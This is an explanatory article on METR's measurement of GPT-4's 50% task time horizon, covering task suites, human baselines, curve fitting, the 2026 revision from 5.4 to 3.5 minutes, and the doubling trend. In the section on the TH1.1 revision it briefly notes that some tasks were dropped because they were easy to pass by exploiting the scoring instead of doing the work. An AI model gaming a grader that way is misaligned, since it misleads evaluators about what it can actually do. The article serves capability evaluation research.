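# METR's estimate that GPT-4 had a five-minute task time horizon

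## What METR tested and how GPT-4 did

In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the original GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, would succeed half the time at software tasks that take skilled people about five minutes. GPT-4 was one of 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested with the same procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The unrounded GPT-4 figure was 5.4 minutes, according to a table that METR (2026) published when it revised the estimate down to 3.5 minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) later expanded the paper to cover newer models and presented it as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

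METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act on a computer. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. It runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though OpenAI and several others have given it access to their models and free usage.

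METR rated tasks by human time because scores on ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are hard to compare, such as 70% on one and 40% on another. Once the best models approach full marks, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Some benchmarks also include only problems that the models of the day got wrong, which skews any comparison with people. Comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025 on a single benchmark would reveal little, but human working time covers a range wide enough for both.

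In its announcement of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that models beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not carry out a substantial project alone. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any one of them. If so, models should fail more often on longer tasks, and they did. The best models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. The researcher Richard Ngo had already proposed describing AI systems by the length of task at which they outperform experts, and METR built a way to measure something similar.

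The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to a model's results predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time skilled people take to do the task, not the time the model takes. METR explains on its page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-minute horizon does not mean that GPT-4 could work unattended for five minutes.

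In practice, succeeding "half the time" at a given task length falls somewhere between always solving half the tasks and having even odds on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the numbers, opens its page *METR Time Horizons* by describing the figure as the longest task a model can complete, but its own summary of the method further down the page contradicts this.

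### The tasks

METR assembled 170 tasks from three suites. The examples below, all from Kwa and colleagues, show how far apart the two ends are.

| Human time | Suite | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Choose the shell script (a file of system commands) from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md" |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
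| 56 minutes | HCAST | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | HCAST | Make a program for testing stock trades about 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip |

HCAST supplies 97 of the tasks. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and range in length from about a minute to 30 hours. Each has written instructions of anywhere from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, some starting files, and a program that scores the result. METR wanted tasks that require economically useful skills, and did not seek out the tasks models were worst at. The 97 tasks fall into 46 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and the analysis gives less weight to each task from a large family so that no one kind of problem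 dominates the results.

RE-Bench contributes seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. In one, the contestant receives a language model with a scrambled table of word representations and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, the contestant has to turn GPT-2 into a good chatbot.

The remaining 66 tasks are the software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that took people more than a minute, so the other two suites could not measure those models. Some tasks involve choosing which of several files probably contains a password, or which team in a company should look into an alert. Others involve filling in one missing word of code or doing a little arithmetic. METR drafted 71 tasks without running any model on them,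 to avoid biasing the set for or against AI, and then dropped those that more than one of the people tested got wrong.

Kwa and colleagues also compare tasks of different lengths to paid work. A task of about one minute resembles a component of paid work. A task of about ten minutes is comparable to the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package, so GPT-4's five-minute horizon falls short of that step. A client might pay for a task on its own only once it takes about an hour.

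### How METR timed people

The study includes more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR paid outside professionals, whom it calls baseliners. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR discarded attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool.

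Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, compared with 236 of the 249 attempts at SWAA questions. METR set the length of an HCAST task as the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of five and 20 minutes, the geometric mean is 10 minutes, while the ordinary average is 12.5. METR preferred the geometric mean because completion times for the same task tend to differ by multiples, with a few very slow attempts, and because it predicted the models' results better. For the 21 HCAST tasks without a successful timed attempt, researchers estimated the length from informal trial runs and similar tasks.

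METR timed people differently on the other two suites. On RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task has the same length and only the scores vary. SWAA questions take two or three seconds to answer, and the usual setup would have added seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. METR's own staff therefore answered them in a purpose-built web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. They made four timed attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in question.

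### How METR ran and scored GPT-4

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connected GPT-4 to a scaffold, a program that lets a model use tools. In the simple scaffold METR used, called modular-public, the model reasons in writing and then issues one command in Python or in Bash, the standard command language of Linux systems. The scaffold runs the command and shows the model the output or error message. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. The scaffold also trims the session record when it grows too long for the model to take in. For the SWAA questions, which don't require running anything, METR used a plain prompt with a few worked examples.

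GPT-4 made about eight separate attempts at each task, with no instructions tailored to individual tasks, and a program scored each attempt. METR converted continuous scores to pass or fail using a human-level threshold. For HCAST, the threshold was the target that baseliners had aimed for, and for RE-Bench it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

METR spent little time trying to improve GPT-4's results. Most of the tuning effort went to two much later models, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at two to three engineer-weeks each. Kwa and colleagues describe their results in general as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do. A better scaffold might have raised GPT-4's score, but it's unclear by how much.

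METR tested GPT-4 0314, named for its release date of 14 March. Its average success rates appear here alongside those of two earlier models and two later ones.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 97% | 30% | 2% |
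| o1 (2024) | 100% | 54% | 7% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both nearly perfect on the single-step SWAA questions, so these hardly separate the two models. The gap was much larger on HCAST, where GPT-3.5 completed about one attempt in a hundred and GPT-4 nearly one in four. GPT-4's zero on RE-Bench is less informative than it looks, because passing required matching what an expert achieves in a full working day, and any partial progress below that counted as failure.

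GPT-4's five-minute time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results on all 170 tasks crosses a 50% success rate. The tasks ranged from questions that take seconds, which GPT-4 almost always got right, to day-long projects, which it never completed. METR had no separate set of five-minute tasks, and GPT-4's average success rate on each of the three suites was far from 50%. SWAA questions take at most 30 seconds, HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes, and every RE-Bench task is rated at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between SWAA and HCAST limits how well they can measure horizons that fall within it, and five minutes is close to the gap's upper edge.

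### How models of GPT-4's generation failed

The gap between 98% on single steps and 23% on HCAST suggests that something goes wrong when a task requires several steps in a row. To find out what, METR staff read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, and gave each run one label. GPT-4 1106 is the November 2023 version, a close relative of the model with the five-minute figure, so its runs are only indirect evidence about that model.

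The most common failure in the GPT-4 sample was repeating an action that had already failed, such as reissuing a command that had produced an error. This accounted for 12 of the 31 GPT-4 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Giving up early accounted for 8 GPT-4 failures and 16 o1 failures. METR used this label for runs in which the model stopped partway and submitted either nonsense or an answer it had not checked. The other categories differed less between the models. Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 GPT-4 failures and 7 o1 failures, and a bad plan or the wrong choice of tool accounted for 4 and 6, respectively. One run in each sample did not fit any of these categories.

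In one transcript that illustrates this repetition, a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024 was asked to debug a small amount of Python and introduced a new error by misplacing a backslash. It tried many times to fix the error, never worked out what was wrong, and eventually gave up. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had trouble with this task. It put code in the wrong place and failed several times to move it correctly, but then successfully rewrote the whole file from scratch.

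This fits METR's view of why task length matters. A person who mistypes a command reads the error message and tries something else, which takes perhaps half a minute. If a model can't do this, one mistake can end the run, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. A SWAA question requires only a single answer, so a model has no chance to get stuck partway through.

The failure counts for GPT-4 1106 and o1 are hard to compare directly. Since o1 solved more of the tasks, the ones it failed were harder on average, and Kwa and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why it gave up early so often. The two models also ran on different scaffolds. GPT-4 1106 used modular-public, which carries out the single command the model proposes at each step. METR ran o1 on triframe, which has the model draft six candidate commands at each step, rate them all, and proceed with the best. Three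 of the six are deliberately drafted without regard to the current plan, for variety. Triframe could well break a loop that a simpler scaffold would let run, so some of the drop from 12 repeated failures to 2 may be due to the scaffold rather than the model.

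## How the five-minute figure is calculated and revised

The curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's results has this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a given task, and t is the time a human takes to complete it. The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a probability. Large positive numbers give values close to 1, large negative ones give values close to 0, and zero gives one half. METR estimates the other two quantities from the model's results. The slope, β, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon.

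h is the 50% horizon because, for a task that takes people exactly h minutes, the two logarithms are equal and the formula gives σ(β × 0) = σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, whatever the slope. The number in the brackets is positive for shorter tasks, which puts the probability above 0.5, and negative for longer ones, which puts it below.

The formula adapts item response theory, a statistical method used in many standardized tests to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Instead of estimating difficulty, Kwa and colleagues set it equal to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete the task. This lets them express a model's ability in minutes, independent of which other models were tested. It also requires assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

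METR fits h and β for each model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so nine variants of one puzzle get a weight of one third each and together count as three tasks. In a 2026 research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry found that removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

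### A worked example

METR's follow-up study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's task suite. The slope is per doubling of task length, so the logarithms below are base 2. GPT-4's own slope may differ somewhat, and the percentages are only illustrative.

Take h = 5.4 minutes and a task of one minute. The base-2 logarithm of 5.4 is 2.43 and that of 1 is 0. Multiplying the difference by 0.6 gives 1.46, and σ(1.46) is 0.81, so the predicted success rate is 81%. The same steps give these values for other lengths:

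| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95% |
| 1 minute | 81% |
| 5.4 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 29% |
| 1 hour | 11% |
| 8 hours | 2% |

On this curve, GPT-4's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, from just over four in five for one-minute tasks to about one in nine for hour-long tasks.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is 1.39, and dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so GPT-4's 80% horizon would be about five times shorter than its 50% horizon, or about 1.1 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gabor Gulyas (2026) replaced the logistic curve with one that could take any shape as long as it never rose as tasks got longer, and obtained an 80% horizon of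 49 seconds for GPT-4.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the easy tasks and the hard tasks separately. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, describes one odd effect of this in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). If a model improves on tasks that it completes only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can go down, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve and lower it at the short end.

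Results on tasks much shorter or longer than a model's horizon can also move the 50% point. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong forum post by shash42, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it completed no tasks that took two to four hours. Failures on trivial tasks also have a large effect. Barry notes that if a curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the model manages only 90%, the fitted curve becomes noticeably shallower. Both effects matter for GPT-4 because most of the evidence for its horizon comes from tasks much shorter or longer than five minutes.

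### The confidence interval

METR's 95% confidence interval for the 5.4-minute estimate is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, or about a factor of two in each direction. Kwa describes that width as typical of METR's estimates before it began to run out of tasks that were hard enough for the newest models.

The 95% interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates using a different set of tasks. METR's software draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks inside each family and the runs at each task, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and left out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons. Drawing whole families first makes the interval wider than drawing runs alone would. The wider interval is appropriate because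 a model that fails one crossword task will probably fail the next one.

Much of this uncertainty affects all models in the same direction. Models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so a harder selection of tasks lowers every model's horizon. A comparison between GPT-4 and another model is therefore somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

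The bootstrap treats the shape of the curve and the human times as fixed, although the human times contain considerable errors. Barry thinks the main source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which the interval does cover. When he tried reasonable alternatives for the other steps, the results mostly fell inside the existing intervals.

### What "half the time" hides

METR's GPT-5 example, in which the model solved some tasks every time and others never, is typical of METR's results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's public data on 26 models and 228 tasks. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If runs were independent and the fitted success rates were correct, the figure would be about 60%.

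The 60% figure is this high because most tasks are far from any given model's horizon, where the curve predicts near-certain success or failure. At the horizon, eight independent attempts at a task, each with a 50% chance of success, would all have the same result less than 1% of the time.

The counts cover all 26 models, but if GPT-4 behaved like the rest, its 50% mostly reflects a mixture of five-minute tasks it could do and five-minute tasks it couldn't. Retrying a task it had failed would then help less than if runs were independent, in which case two attempts at a 50% task would produce at least one success 75% of the time. Eight runs at one task would also be much less informative than single runs at eight different tasks.

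The logistic formula has no term for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Jonas Moss added one in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), letting each task's difficulty vary around the level predicted by how long it takes humans. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Any claim about how long a task GPT-4 could do reliably is therefore much more doubtful than its 50% figure.

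### From 5.4 minutes to 3.5

In January 2026 METR replaced its original measurement, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The new estimates are lower for both of the 2023 versions of GPT-4 that METR remeasured. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | down 35% |
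| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | down 57% |

METR added 73 tasks, all from parts of HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, and removed 15. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept: the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for another 13, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite are unchanged. The removed and changed tasks generally had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring programs, or were easy to pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

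METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs. It switched evaluation software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch can't explain the lower figure for GPT-4 0314, because METR ran that model on the new tasks while still using Vivaria.

METR tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on both task suites using both Vivaria and Inspect, which gives a rough idea of how much the tasks matter. On Vivaria, its horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and 6 minutes with the new ones, a drop of 35%, the same as for GPT-4 0314. Moving to Inspect also lowered GPT-4o's horizon, from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes on the old tasks but only from 6 to 5 minutes on the new ones. The new software might account for some of the larger drop in GPT-4 1106's horizon, but METR made no such comparison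 for that model.

The new value for GPT-4 0314 is well within the old interval, while GPT-4 1106's is slightly below it. METR cautions that the intervals describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. It considers TH1.1 an improvement overall but thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 3.5-minute figure therefore reflects both repairs to faulty tasks and a slight change in what is being measured. The revision also raised the estimates for several newer models, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023.

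The revision has a modest effect on predicted success rates. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, lowering h from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes reduces the predicted success rate from 81% to 75% on one-minute tasks and from 11% to 8% on one-hour tasks.

### The regularization error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Barry explains that METR's software had been maximizing the likelihood minus a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. This penalty, a form of regularization used to discourage extreme values, made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

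When the curve becomes flatter but still matches a model's average success rate, it pivots around a point near the middle of the task range. Flattening therefore shortens the time horizon of a weak model, whose curve crosses 50% at a task length below that point, and lengthens the horizon of a strong model, whose curve crosses 50% above it.

GPT-4 is among the weakest models in TH1.1, so its 3.5-minute estimate was probably a little too low. The correction changed recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Even a 20% increase would raise GPT-4's estimate only to 4.2 minutes.

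Outside estimates are close to METR's. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4 at 4 minutes when they fitted METR's public data with a single slope shared by all models. They took that approach from Barry, who had tested how well various curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, one at a time. The shared slope predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Gulyas's more flexible curve gave 3.1 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 2.0 for GPT-4 1106.

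### Why this part of the scale is hard to measure

GPT-4's 50% point lies near the upper edge of the gap between SWAA and most of HCAST. Few tasks fall in that gap, so the point's location depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues call the logistic fit fairly good but note that success rates jump between the two suites. Kwa says the error bars would be very wide without SWAA, though he considers its questions lower in quality than some existing easy benchmarks.

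The tasks just above the gap raise a different problem. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead converted human time into difficulty for AI using a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and used the same spline for all models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so METR's 20-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than its 3-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

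All the estimates of GPT-4's horizon fall in this flat stretch, where a small change in success rate produces a large change in the horizon. With a slope of 0.6, success near the horizon falls by about 15 percentage points per doubling of task length, so raising the success rate by five points would lengthen the horizon by about a quarter. If the curve were a quarter as steep, the same five points would multiply the horizon by 2.5. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a moderate change in the task suite could have cut GPT-4 1106's horizon by more than half.

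Nguyen and Fithian found that the logistic curve fits worst for models of the GPT-4 era. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the observed success rates level off over a range of task lengths, while the logistic curve keeps falling. Their own curves capture this plateau, and for some of these models they give horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals.

To check that they were not fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from those six AI models. For most individual AI models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for the flat stretch comes from all the AI models together, so it gives stronger reason to doubt GPT-4's five-minute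 figure than to accept any particular replacement.

The same analysis gives METR's numbers some unexpected support. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models scores each AI model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting anything to minutes. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's logarithmic scale, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved model less closely. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because an AI model's score depends on the whole task range, of which the flat stretch is only a small part. They argue that if difficulty does level off there, METR's estimate is still a valuable measure of ability but shouldn't be called a time horizon.

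GPT-4's rank among AI models is therefore more certain than its time horizon in minutes, at least relative to much weaker or stronger models. Models with similar time horizons can still change places even when the overall rankings match this closely. GPT-4 1106 was well ahead of the original GPT-4 in TH1, almost level with it in TH1.1, and behind it in Gulyas's refit.

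## GPT-4's place in the seven-month doubling trend

GPT-4's time horizon is one point on METR's widely shared chart of AI progress, which plots the 50% time horizon of each leading model against the date its developer announced it. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to 12 models by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points:

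log₂ h = a + b × d

Here h is a model's horizon, d is its release date in days, and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculated this interval with the same bootstrap it used for GPT-4's interval, refitting the line each time. The line runs from GPT-2 in February 2019, at about 2 seconds, to o3 in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. METR later listed o3 at 94 minutes in its TH1 results. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

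The data points before GPT-4 are rougher than the later ones. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work with METR's scaffold, so METR assigned it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, reasoning that the far stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested their closest substitutes and plotted the results at the originals' release dates.

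### Doublings before and after GPT-4

GPT-4's original time horizon of 5.4 minutes (324 seconds) is 162 times GPT-2's 2 seconds. That is about 7.3 doublings in the 1,489 days between the two releases, or one every 203 days, close to the 207-day doubling time from the full regression.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days after GPT-4's release. METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes under TH1 and 320 minutes under TH1.1. The TH1 estimate is about 5.7 doublings above GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, and the TH1.1 estimate is 6.5 doublings above GPT-4's revised 3.5 minutes.

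| Stretch | Days per doubling, TH1 value for GPT-4 | Days per doubling, TH1.1 value for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 203 | 222 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 | 151 |

Lowering GPT-4's point makes the line up to it shallower and the line after it steeper. The change to GPT-4's value accounts for most of the drop in doubling time from 172 to 151 days. That change alone would shorten the doubling time to 155 days, while changing only Opus 4.5's value would shorten it to 167.

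Each of these doubling times is calculated from only two models, unlike METR's regression, so it is sensitive to an error in either model's horizon. Using the high end of GPT-4's original 95% interval instead of the low end changes the TH1 figure for the second stretch from 144 to 205 days. The Opus 4.5 value also predates the March 2026 regularization fix, which METR says lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering that value by the full 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 159 days.

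### METR's regressions since 2023

METR's own fits use all the leading models in each period:

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of 196 days is slightly shorter than the paper's 207 days because METR had by then added models released up to November 2025. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows 3.6-fold in a year. It grows about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

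GPT-4's position in the series helps explain why the revision changed one rate and not the other. GPT-4 0314 is the first point in the fit from 2023 onward, and the points at either end of a fitted line affect its slope the most. METR attributes the faster rate to lower values for the GPT-4 versions and higher values for recent models, such as a 55% rise for GPT-5. In the fit from 2019 onward, three older models come before GPT-4, and METR kept their TH1 values because it did not test them on the new tasks. Lowering GPT-4's value therefore mostly puts a bend in the series, and METR found that the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

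GPT-4's revision can't fully explain the faster recent growth, because the fit from 2024 onward excludes both 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its doubling time still fell from 109 to 89 days. The changes are also not large compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals for the fits from 2023 onward, 129 to 211 days under TH1 and 107 to 161 days under TH1.1, overlap considerably.

### Why METR trusts the trend more than any point

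Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of growth than in any one model's horizon because many of the errors in the estimates are shared across models. If choosing easy tasks doubled every model's estimated horizon, every point on the logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance and the slope would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler also found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

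Forecasts also depend much more on the growth rate of horizons than on their length. Kwa and colleagues give the example of growing from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a month of work, which they count as 167 hours. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If horizons were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, but if doubling took twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. GPT-4's revision from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes is about 0.6 of a doubling, so it would hardly affect a forecast if every other model's horizon had fallen by the same proportion.

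METR's revision moved the estimated time horizons of old and new models in opposite directions. Errors probably cancel best between models of similar ability, because their horizons depend on many of the same tasks. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take seconds or minutes and GPT-5's on tasks that take hours, so improving one part of the suite can change the gap between them. The argument that shared errors cancel is sound, but it applies less to a comparison between GPT-4 and a recent model than to one between two recent models.

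### Two checks on the rate

METR first tried to measure the trend using only HCAST and RE-Bench. It tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, starting with GPT-4 0314, and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. The error bars were very wide, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. METR therefore added the SWAA questions and extended the trend back to 2019.

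Kwa and colleagues later used the fit without SWAA as a check. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added, it gave a doubling time of 172 days for 2023 to 2025, and they found that this line, extended backward, agreed with the trend since 2019. The difference between 172 and 207 days is within the margin of error. This is some evidence that the SWAA questions did not create the trend, but the check has only two models from 2023, so it depends even more on GPT-4 than the main regression does.

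The second check used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects. Annotators had sorted the problems by how long they would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each range as the human time and calculated horizons for six models. The growth again looked exponential, but the doubling time was only about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

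Part of this difference probably comes from underestimating how long the easy problems take. METR's baseliners attempted four problems from the shortest group and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, but the calculation used 3.9 minutes. On two problems from the one-to-four-hour group, they took two to three hours each, about as long as expected. If the easy problems take longer than their labels, the weaker models' horizons are too short and the trend is too steep. From GPT-4 1106 to o1, the horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.2 to 51 minutes, but less than fivefold on METR's tasks, from 8.6 to 39 minutes. The check therefore supports exponential growth on a second set of tasks, but it is poor evidence for any particular rate.

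### One exponential, or faster growth since 2024?

METR fits a single exponential because it is the simplest curve that matches the data. In the original analysis it had an R² of at least 0.96, while a linear increase in minutes and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate increases, but they thought that with only 12 models the extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve a forecast. METR rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because its early part looks like an exponential. Until growth slows, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

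The original data already contained some evidence of faster growth. Kwa and colleagues found o3 above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

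The change looks sharper in the TH1.1 values, which put nearly all the growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 after the spring of 2024. The horizon less than doubled in the 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 0314, at 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, at 5 or 6 minutes depending on METR's evaluation software. Over the next 18 months it doubled six times, from 5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320, or about once every 93 days.

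Distances on this part of the chart are hard to interpret because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth, which they call entirely empirical, since release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields, which also suit reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Kwa and colleagues had suggested that training models to take many actions in sequence might explain the faster growth since 2024. They thought such training was more likely than not to speed up the trend, but that it could be only a one-time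 boost.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results: one with a constant doubling time, a quadratic, a power law, and one that levels off. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts differed. The 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with a constant doubling time, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic curve.

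A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier models badly. The researcher expected a constant doubling time or a slightly faster power law to fit best over the whole period. Moss's main analysis had started with GPT-4, the oldest model in TH1.1, and Moss then added an appendix combining TH1 and TH1.1. The older models are useful evidence against a strongly curved trend since 2019, but they help less in deciding whether growth changed pace in 2024, because a single smooth curve through all the points can miss a recent break.

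### From hours to months

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one month. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so a model with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as a person does. Their central estimate for when models would reach it was mid-2029. They give the start of the 80% interval as mid-2028, but its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. If the 2024–2025 rate continued, they expected models to reach it in 2027 or even late 2026. These estimates don't account for changes in the trend or for differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work, which the researchers consider the larger sources of uncertainty.

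By early 2026 progress was faster than the long-run rate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few difficult tasks left. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.

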